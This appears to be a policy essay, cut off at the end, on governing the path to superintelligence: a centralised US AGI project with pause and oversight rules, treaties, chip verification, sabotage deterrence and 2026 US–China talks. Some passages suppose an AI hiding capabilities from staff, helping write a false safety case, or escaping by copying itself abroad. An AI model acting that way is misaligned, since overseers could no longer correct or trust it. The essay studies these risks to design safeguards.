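The recent debate began with Situational Awareness, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. The chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all intellectual work as well as people. Aschenbrenner expected the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and to work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of the technical forecasts examined were on track by May 2026, but that the companies had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. The predicted date for the project itself has not yet passed.

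Aschenbrenner supports a central project mainly because he thinks it would end racing between American companies, allow military-grade security, let one authority slow development, and put the decisions in public hands.

**Racing.** Competing companies may neglect safety for fear of losing. Each might prefer to give up some of its lead to do safety research, but can't be sure the others would do the same. Merging a country's companies into one project would remove this problem within that country. But *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that regulation could also restrain the companies, and that competition gives them a reason to look for faults in one another's systems.

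The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and gains three more by pooling its chips. It could then spend up to nine months on safety. But if China responds by merging its own developers and gains four months, the American lead falls to five months, shorter than at the start.

**Security.** Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed people, so outsiders cannot check it. But Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study with a similar but milder finding, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights.

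The government could give that help to several companies without merging them. A merger would leave fewer places to attack, but spies would try harder to get in. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. Merging them reduces the danger only if the single project's risk is below 27% even with the extra attacks.

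**Slowing down.** Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could set one threshold for pausing, without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. This is probably the strongest of the four premises, because a government that only licensed developers would need all of them to comply. But Forethought warns that if a government created the project to beat China, its leaders would find it politically hard to pause while China continued.

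*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a report from MIRI, compares a US national project with continued light regulation of private companies. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. It rates the national project as better on misuse but worse on war and on the risk that a harmful regime becomes permanent. These ratings are judgements, but they suggest that centralisation alone would do little to reduce the risk of losing control, which is the risk that most worries its supporters.

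Aschenbrenner argues for public control because no chief executive should have sole command of what may be the most powerful weapon ever built. Companies make parts for American nuclear weapons, but they are not allowed to possess a complete one. He adds that constitutions, courts and military law have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". Ackerman (2026) has very different politics but also supports public control. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* calls for taking the technology away from "oligarchs".

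Even if the government ran or owned the project, a president, a few officials and a contractor's senior staff would probably make most of the decisions, and secrecy would keep voters from learning about many of them. How much control the public had would therefore depend on the project's internal rules.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a set of such rules, consisting of seven safety features based on expert interviews and the practices of other dangerous industries. The paper assumes that the American government has already centralised development, and takes no position on whether centralisation is wise.

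**Reporting.** Technical staff will usually notice a dangerous capability first, but the news may not reach anyone who can act on it. Staff would therefore have to report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set multiple. Urgent reports would go through a channel like CRITIC, the American system for alerting the president to grave threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could appeal anonymously through a representative.

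Reports tied to progress would keep up with an intelligence explosion better than quarterly ones. At ten times today's pace, a report for each doubling of training efficiency would be due about every two weeks. But if a system hid a capability from the project's staff, they could not report it to the president.

**Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff could order a halt to a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. This guards against managers who ignore warnings. One designated person would carry out the halt, and would have no contact with the model so that the model could not dissuade them. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval, to limit sabotage. The president could also order a halt, but only through the designated person, because a data centre cut off from outside networks cannot have a remote switch.

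Staff would also have to pass checkpoints before and after the main training run, before using a model internally and before giving it further permissions. At each one, they would present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a sound safety case for a system much more capable than today's. The project would then have to wait, so the rule does not depend on anybody detecting the danger. The rule could still fail if the system helped write a persuasive but false safety case.

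Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding power over new training runs and internal uses, so that the project's leaders could not approve their own work. Riskier decisions would need a supermajority. If that meant two-thirds of a five-member board, two members could stop a model from advancing. The board would judge technical safety but would not decide how to use the system against rivals.

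Once the AI systems outperformed the board's members, the board would need AI to help it check those systems. A monopoly would make this harder because no other developer would have a comparable system. The project could train a second family of models for the board, with separate staff and data. That would be expensive and would lose some of the efficiency that justified the merger.

An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the rules and look for ways the safety methods could fail. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Because its members would not decide whether to proceed, they would have less reason to understate the risk. Once the AI systems had surpassed the auditors, the auditors could still examine access logs and approvals. The risk estimates would be less reliable, since even now nobody has a proven method for making them.

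**Intelligence and crisis planning.** A body separate from the builders would track China's progress, because the builders might exaggerate it to justify going faster. It would also prepare for a threat of war, the theft of model weights, an American pause, a Chinese breakthrough and an attempted coup by people inside the project. Much of this work would remain useful after an intelligence explosion because foreign governments would still have recognisable interests, but plans for dealing with a foreign superintelligence would be largely guesswork.

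**Verification technology.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check limits on AI, including controls built into chips, so that a pause would be possible despite distrust of China. Hardware limits can work even if nobody understands the AI system, so this feature might outlast most of the others. But the technology has to be ready first, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites estimates of about 18 months for convincing prototypes of one design and several years to develop and deploy such controls.

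**Limits on automated research.** The board would approve red lines on the authority of AIs that do research, and a limit on how much they could speed it up. If research went 30 times as fast, it might need at least 30 times as much human review, so a project with 200 reviewers would need at least 6,000. The speed limit is meant to keep research from moving faster than people can oversee it, and would be of little use once that had happened.

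### Objections to a single project

Critics worry that merging AI projects would create a single point of failure. How serious this is depends on whether rival systems could expose or contain one that went wrong. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal wherever it arose, a merger would help, because five projects would mean five chances of disaster. But if rivals could contain a failed system, a merger would remove that protection. Containment is quite plausible early in the transition, when several developers may have systems of similar ability, but becomes less so as one system pulls ahead.

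Forethought concludes, with much uncertainty, that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it concentrates power. A company with competitors has to sell access to good models to stay in business, but a monopoly would share them only if its rules required it to, and its leaders might change the rules. One response is to limit the project to basic training and safety tests, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would reduce the project's economic power, but its staff would still have the best model to themselves.

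A government project might also alarm rivals more than a private one would. Harris and Harris think that it would use too much electricity to hide, and that China would speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project, perhaps by delaying shipments of the transformers and generators that American data centres import. But they argue that China would do much the same to a private company close to superintelligence. That may be true of espionage, but an openly military project would make it harder for Chinese leaders to believe American assurances about how the system would be used.

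Slow procurement is easier to address. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, including people in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris propose that the Department of Energy supervise the project and oversee security and control, while companies do the research. They also want funding that does not expire each year, because a budget dispute in Congress could otherwise freeze the project. Money is another reason to involve companies. Forecasters expected the big cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget.

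Military secrecy would also drive away talent. Harris and Harris say that Chinese nationals make up a large fraction of researchers at American developers, which they treat as a security risk. Excluding them might stop some spies, but the project would lose many excellent researchers, including people who work on safety. Other researchers would refuse to live under constant surveillance or to build a weapon.

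Outsiders would also find it harder to scrutinize the work. METR could publish at least some of what it learned at Anthropic, and Hugging Face could announce a break-in on its servers. A classified project might have kept both secret. Harris and Harris propose legal protection for whistleblowers and direct contact between overseers and researchers, because companies' policy staff often filter what officials hear. These measures would inform the overseers but not the public or independent scientists, who have found many of the faults in today's models.

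R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects more broadly that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for far-reaching political control. This is a fair reason to ask for strong evidence that such control is needed, but it does not settle the matter, since few people regret that governments took control of nuclear weapons.

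### The Manhattan Project and Intelsat

Supporters of a central project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that a government can move fast, but its record on control is less encouraging. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about it, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the leaders of an AI project. Yet the secrecy did not stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs from passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union, the rival it mattered most to keep out.

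Scientists on the Manhattan Project had little influence over how the government used their work. As Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, four physicists advised the committee that considered using the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Other scientists petitioned unsuccessfully against using it on Japan. The project also continued after its original purpose disappeared. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience.

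A bomb is also much easier to control than a superintelligence, because it has no goals, cannot copy itself and does nothing until somebody uses it. The Manhattan Project's leaders had to control people and materials, but not a product that could act on its own.

Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global satellite communications system, offers a better example of shared control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had 60.1% of the votes under the 1964 agreement, and that its share could never fall below 50.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision, but it could not make 14 kinds of important decision alone, because they needed another 12.5% of the votes. COMSAT, a private American company, managed the system, and the US president appointed only three of the company's 15 directors.

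The United States later accepted a weaker position under agreements that took effect in 1973, which capped its share at 40% and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. The United States had given up long-term influence in return for control over the early choices, such as what kind of satellite to use.

That bargain would be riskier with superintelligence, because the country that controlled the system at the start might never have to give up control. Members of Intelsat could count on the United States to respect a vote partly because satellites gave it no power to ignore one, but a superintelligence might give it that power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) therefore adds physical safeguards to the voting rules. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access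 to kill switches. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. A joint project would need a treaty, but a national project could similarly divide the decryption keys among branches of government.

### Who would command the system

Harris and Harris start from the nuclear chain of command, which has to be quick, secure and answerable to elected leaders, and which sometimes lets officers below the president act when there is no time to ask. Whoever commands a nuclear weapon decides little more than where to aim it and whether to launch, but a person with access to a superintelligent system could ask it for almost anything, including help in getting round the chain of command. Harris and Harris suggest checking instructions before they reach the most dangerous models, and forbidding anyone to consult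 a highly persuasive model alone.

The chain of command should treat stopping the system, giving it a task and changing its standing goals as separate powers. Stopping it is usually the easiest to reverse, so one responsible official should be able to do it. A task might need one or several approvals, depending on how much harm it could do. Changing the system's goals should be the hardest, because it affects every later task. In Forethought's international design, such a change needs a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (at least six of the nine it proposes). A national project could require the president, the safety board and a committee of Congress to all approve the change.

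A president who tells the system to find weaknesses in the electricity grid is giving it an ordinary task. But if he tells it to put his instructions above those of the courts, he is trying to change its goals, even if he phrases this as a task. Somebody has to tell the two apart, and officials who owe their jobs to the president may hesitate to do so.

Armies have a further safeguard because carrying out an illegal order takes many people, and some of them may refuse. An automated project could do without most of those people. One researcher told Harris and Harris that a single executive might eventually control OpenAI's most advanced work. Designers could instead instruct the system to refuse illegal orders, although this would make it harder to command. The best compromise is probably to let the system decline to act but never resist being stopped or corrected, in which case the safeguard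 would depend on the rules about who may correct it.

If an intelligence explosion gave one project a decisive advantage, even good rules might not bind its leaders. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project could then determine what happened to the world next, and would give power back to others only if it chose to. The government would therefore have to divide control of the system before anyone had that advantage, so that no single group inside the project could take full control.

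An AI safety institute could supply some of the experts for this work. Hastings-Woodhouse names the American institute as an obvious source of board members. An institute's staff could also test models at each checkpoint, try to break the project's safeguards and examine proposed changes to the system's goals. But an institute that answered to the project's director would have the same problem as a company's own safety team. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that the two jobs conflicted, and Congress gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

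The institute's director, budget and reports would therefore need the same legal protection as those of a certifier of private systems. The institute would also need a power other than fines, because fining a state project would only move public money from one account to another. The law could require the institute's written approval before the project passes each checkpoint. The president would then have to ask Congress to change the law before overruling the institute. This would be slow, but people outside the project would know about the dispute.

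## Controlling advanced AI between states

A safety institute might block its own country's project, but it has no authority over other countries' projects. A system that escapes in one country can copy itself to computers in another. Even a system that stays under control can threaten other countries, because its owners may use it against them. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might strike first to prevent this.

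Suppose three states run advanced projects, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its systems under control. The chance that all three succeed is 73%. If one state works much harder on control and raises its chance to 99%, the joint chance rises only to 80%. The extra work probably also slows that state down, which lets the others catch up.

States could try to control each other's development of advanced AI through agreement, deterrence or dominance. Under an agreement, states accept limits and check that the others keep to them. Under deterrence, each state threatens to wreck any rival project that goes too far. A state that seeks dominance tries to get so far ahead that it can set the rules for everyone. These approaches overlap, since an agreement needs some penalty for cheating, and a state that is ahead can use its lead to bargain for better terms.

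### The off switch

Barnett and Scher want the world to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. One country's shutdown order covers only the companies and data centres its law can reach. Governments could build the switch without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because building it does not commit them to using it. But Barnett and Scher do want governments to use it eventually, for a halt that might last decades.

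A halt could be an emergency response, a pause of months to years, or a long moratorium. If the United States had a large lead, it could pause alone and use the time to negotiate with China. Pausing would also show that it took the danger seriously, since a country wouldn't give up a lead without good reason. If it had little or no lead, the two countries would have to stop together.

Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three other futures and rate the main risks in each.

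| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The comparison makes the off switch look better than it should, because the ratings are for a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving such a halt separately, as a drawback. A halt that one power secretly ignored would deserve much worse ratings for war and loss of control.

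Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as partial precedents. The Biological Weapons Convention is also a warning, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The Montreal Protocol worked much better, partly because industry could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals. They concede that such technologies often had only modest short-term benefits, while AI will probably be extremely useful up to the point where development has to stop.

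*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept using today's beneficial AI. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher accepts that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous work from harmless. Penalties for violators might range from sanctions to the destruction of their infrastructure.

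### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments slow AI development rather than halt it, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters call it "Plan A" because they are recommending it rather than predicting it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains the deal:

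1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace the existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The forecasters think this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which the other side may inspect.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same time in both countries.
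5. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

China might accept the deal because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. Americans might refuse because they would lose their lead. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that China would go from having about a tenth of America's compute before the deal to more than half in 2040, and would also catch up on algorithms.

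Plan A keeps AI development going because its designers doubt that a deal would last. For example, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. A secret project might also catch up during a long pause. Despite these risks, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment were still unsolved.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and that he thinks there would be a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even then. He now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China.

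Forethought's main objection to Plan A is that it would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. The deal holds back software but lets the world keep adding chips, perhaps reaching a hundred times as many by 2033 and a hundred times more again by 2040. The forecasters themselves estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

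Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips and improving software slowly. The drawback for safety is that large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to oversee than smaller ones that do not. However, a freeze is easier to reverse than a buildup, which is a good reason to begin with it. Governments could add chips later if the freeze proved to be a mistake, but nobody would want to destroy thousands of profitable data centres once they were built.

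### Checking that the other side complies

Neither country would trust the other's word, so an agreement depends on verification. Inspectors need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is developing AI in secret. No single method can establish all three, so a treaty would combine several.

| Layer | What it could detect | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Chips that leave a declared data centre | Ready, if governments grant access |
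| Location checks by the chips | Chips smuggled to another country | Possible on some chips through software updates |
| Security features inside the chips | Programs that differ from the declared ones | Companies sell versions for privacy, but these have not faced a determined state |
| Devices on the network cables | Chips working together on a secret training run | Needs development |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Activity that does not match the declared work | Needs development |
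| Interviews and protected whistleblowers | Hidden sites and banned research | Ready, if staff can speak safely |
| Satellites and spies | Undeclared data centres | In use, with uncertain coverage |

States could start verifying an agreement with site visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. A chip can also estimate its location by measuring how long signals take to reach it from known points. This estimate is accurate to tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to identify the country but not to distinguish a declared building from a secret one nearby.

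Network devices would give inspectors more evidence of what the chips are doing. Thousands of chips training one model exchange data constantly, while chips answering customers' questions need to do so much less. A device could record samples of this traffic, and inspectors could rerun the declared program on a trusted computer to see whether the results matched the samples. Power sensors would provide a separate check, since a training run has a recognisable pattern of power use.

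An intelligence explosion poses a special problem for these methods because copies of a finished model would do much of the work, and sensors may not distinguish their research from ordinary use by customers. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and at most 20% for research. Inspectors would then have to establish that the supposed customers were not the company's own research agents.

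The layers, like AI overseers, help most if they fail for different reasons. If six independent layers each have a 50% chance of missing a violation, the chance that all six miss it is less than 2%. If one hacking technique defeats the chips, network devices and sensors together, that chance rises to 12.5%. States therefore have reason to keep using human sources even if the technology works well.

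States will also want to protect their secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether the code complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, so it would need to be far simpler and better understood than the systems it inspected.

Time is a bigger obstacle to monitoring than cost. The devices are one to two years away, according to Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add at most about 1% to the price of a new data centre.

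### If AI needs far less compute

All the chip-based layers work only if dangerous AI needs many chips. Suppose a state hides 1.5% of its chips, the share that Plan A estimates would go undetected. If training efficiency kept improving at its present rate, after 27 months the hidden chips could do what the state's entire stock could do when it signed the treaty. The forecasters think a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but that estimate depends on the agreement also slowing algorithmic progress.

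Plan A requires companies to publish their research, and the participating states decide which techniques are too dangerous to use. Publication makes it difficult for a company to hide a breakthrough, but it also lets anyone with hidden chips use it. In a public debate about the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic wanted the American and Chinese governments to restrict the spread of new ideas and station officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. Kokotajlo was open to tougher restrictions but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

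A defender of the plan replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress helps only those with a lot of compute. If that is right, secret projects would benefit much less than the 27-month calculation implies, though a single advance that helps projects with little compute would still be enough to undermine the treaty.

Controls on industrial sites also leave out ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that Plan A might have to cap consumer hardware, or redesign it so that it could not train AI, if production was on course to reach about twice its current level. A treaty that at first covered a few hundred industrial sites could therefore be extended to consumer devices such as games consoles.

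Verification can probably keep working as algorithms gradually improve, if governments keep lowering the compute threshold at which monitoring begins. It would fail if someone discovered a method that let a university laboratory build a superintelligence. Human sources might warn of such a discovery, but inspectors could no longer find everyone able to use it. An agreement based on chips therefore gives governments a limited amount of time, which they have to use to make AI safer.

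### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid. They expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage.

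Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would have a reason to stop a rival's AI project if the rival were close to superintelligence. If the rival lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. They add that AI projects are fairly easy to damage. The rival knows this, so it has a reason not to start. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

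One proposed strategy for states to use against a rival's AI project escalates in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training or make its chips fail more often. After that, it might openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, or bomb the building. The last resort would be wider hostilities. Burying a large data centre would not remove the threat, because construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site during that time.

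Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already the default, but that states need to maintain it. They recommend that states explain which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and open them to inspection so that nobody attacks a harmless one. States would also agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

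A rival has to notice a dangerous project before threatening it. Satellites can find a giant data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that hacking a company's phones or internal messages would often reveal what it is doing. Barnett and Scher agree that projects are probably easy to detect today, but warn that this could change if AI needed fewer chips. A software explosion could also happen in existing data centres. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with its consent, could not measure the company's speed-up precisely, so a spy might know what was happening without knowing whether it justified an attack.

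A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project may struggle to find a target, because the same chips may serve hospitals by day and automate AI research by night, and the owner may keep copies of the weights elsewhere. Barnett and Scher also note that deterrence through sabotage requires a project's security to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage the project. The protections against theft that many experts recommend would gradually weaken this deterrence.

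**Making the threat credible.** Suppose a leader thinks that a rival's project has a 10% chance of ruining the country, and that bombing it has a 5% chance of starting an equally ruinous war. Bombing makes sense if it would end the danger, but not if it would only delay the project and reduce the danger to 7%. A leader who puts the danger at 1% would not bomb the project in either case, and a rival who knew this would not be deterred. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

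Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel and the United States have since bombed nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons, which is much less dangerous than attacking a nuclear power. Cyberattacks are a more plausible threat between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide some attacks, but a victim who mistakes an attack for a software bug will not recognise it as a warning.

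Barnett and Scher argue that detection and sabotage must both happen before the rival gains a decisive advantage. During an intelligence explosion, a government that needed two months to confirm what it had seen and choose a response would probably be too late.

Plan A relies on a similar threat to deter its members from cheating. As Forethought explains, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres.

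Forethought doubts that a country would attack a rival that cheated. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks would also protect the cheat, because China would hesitate to destroy American data centres if it expected to lose its own. It might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could make up most of the economy by the 2030s. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could start a war before anyone had checked it.

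Hendrycks and colleagues answer some of these criticisms by arguing that rivals will sabotage one another whether or not anyone recommends it, so the practical choice is whether to manage the standoff. They also don't expect it to last indefinitely, and think that fear of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. Barnett and Scher suggest that a stable standoff might end up looking much like their off switch. The two groups disagree more about whether threats or negotiations should come first than about the eventual arrangement.

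These criticisms show that sabotage is an unreliable way to prevent superintelligence for long. It is more useful as a backup to an agreement, since states that have agreed on limits and inspections are less likely to misread each other's actions. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. Until they do, a company could unknowingly provoke an attack by scaling up such research.

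### Dominance

Some people favor trying to win the AI race over managing it. Barnett and Scher, who oppose this strategy, trace it to essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. As Barnett and Scher describe it, the United States keeps its lead through export controls and better security, automates AI research, and builds a superintelligence that obeys it. It then uses its technological, military or economic advantage to stop rival projects and impose international rules.

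One argument for a country seeking a secure lead in AI is that treaties can fail, and an authoritarian state that cheated successfully might rule everyone else permanently. A country with a secure lead could also slow down for safety without falling behind, which would not be possible if it were level with its rival. Nor would it need China's consent to the rules, which may be impossible to get.

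But Barnett and Scher list seven challenges that the strategy must meet, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, avoiding misaligned systems, and turning better AI into power over other states. A country with an independent 80% chance of meeting each challenge would have only a 21% chance of meeting all seven. The challenges are not independent, so the true figure could be higher, but speed helps with some and makes others harder. A country that hurries to protect its lead has less time to check that its systems will obey it.

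Hendrycks and colleagues add that China would sabotage such a project before it had to take orders from an American superintelligence.

The early nuclear age is an imperfect test of whether a leading state can stop rivals from catching up. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. Supporters of dominance can reply that a superintelligence would be far better than a few bombs at holding back a rival, which may be true, but only if the superintelligence follows instructions.

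A lead is more useful in bargaining. The United States could offer to share AI's benefits, relax export controls or slow its own companies in return for inspections. Its offer would be worth less once China caught up, so a government that plans to bargain should do so while it is ahead.

### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By late September, their governments had held a first AI dialogue (Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where he and Trump reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis*) but agreed to talk more.

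In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States and China committed to a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another meeting in November, and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. The quoted wording does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or require either side to answer. The countries also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

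An incident channel could still be valuable. If a model's weights escaped to a Chinese data centre, American officials would at least know whom to call. But a channel works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test calls would help, as would a short list of events that both sides promised to report.

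Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. These understandings could make a later treaty easier, but so far they do not oblige either country to do anything an inspector could check.

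The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is more specific. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate", which lets a signatory decide that testing is not appropriate. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts are probably the most useful part, since a country in Australia's position after the Medicare breach would want to hear about an incident within days.

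On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The call is not binding. The UN could give smaller countries a voice they lack in talks between the United States and China, but a framework that included every country would be slow to negotiate, and those two countries, which matter most, could ignore it.

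Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to act. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing irreversible harm. The argument could help a government defend strict rules or persuade a reluctant parliament. It is much less likely to make a great power stop a project it considers vital to its security, because no international court could enforce the duty against it.

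On Guterres's timetable, a framework would be agreed in November 2027. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If the monitoring devices take one to two years to develop, and governments wait for the framework before funding them, the devices could be ready at about the time they are needed or up to a year too late.

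## Which powers must exist beforehand, and what can be left to later

Delays like these matter more as AI research speeds up. Chan and colleagues project that progress could be ten times as fast as it is today about a year and a half after AI systems take over all AI research. AI would then advance ten times as much before each legal deadline as it does now.

| Deadline | Calendar time | Equivalent progress at today's pace |
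|---|---|---|
| New York's incident reports | 72 hours | A month |
| California's incident reports | 15 days | Five months |
| The Super Intelligence Force's policy review | 120 days | More than three years |
| Illinois's independent audits | A year | Ten years |

Public funding would come even later. American agencies begin planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). At the tenfold pace, 15 years' worth of progress would happen between the time an AI safety institute began planning its budget and the start of the fiscal year.

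The tenfold pace is a projection that assumes the returns to research effort hold up and no other bottleneck appears. If the pace only doubled, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, 72 hours would bring six days' worth of progress at the old pace, and today's reporting laws would work about as well as they do now.

The conversion also applies only to AI systems. A hospital would still take just as long to repair its computers, and a two-week-old report of a break-in would still be useful to the victim. But training efficiency would more than double in 15 days, so the developer might have replaced the model before officials read about it.

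Shorter deadlines help much more with reports than with decisions. If a legislature divided every deadline by ten, a developer could probably report an incident in seven hours instead of 72, since much of the report would come straight from its logs. But the Super Intelligence Force could not fit 120 days of consultation into 12 without dropping most of it. For decisions, a government would do better to finish the slow part before the intelligence explosion starts.

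### Deciding in advance

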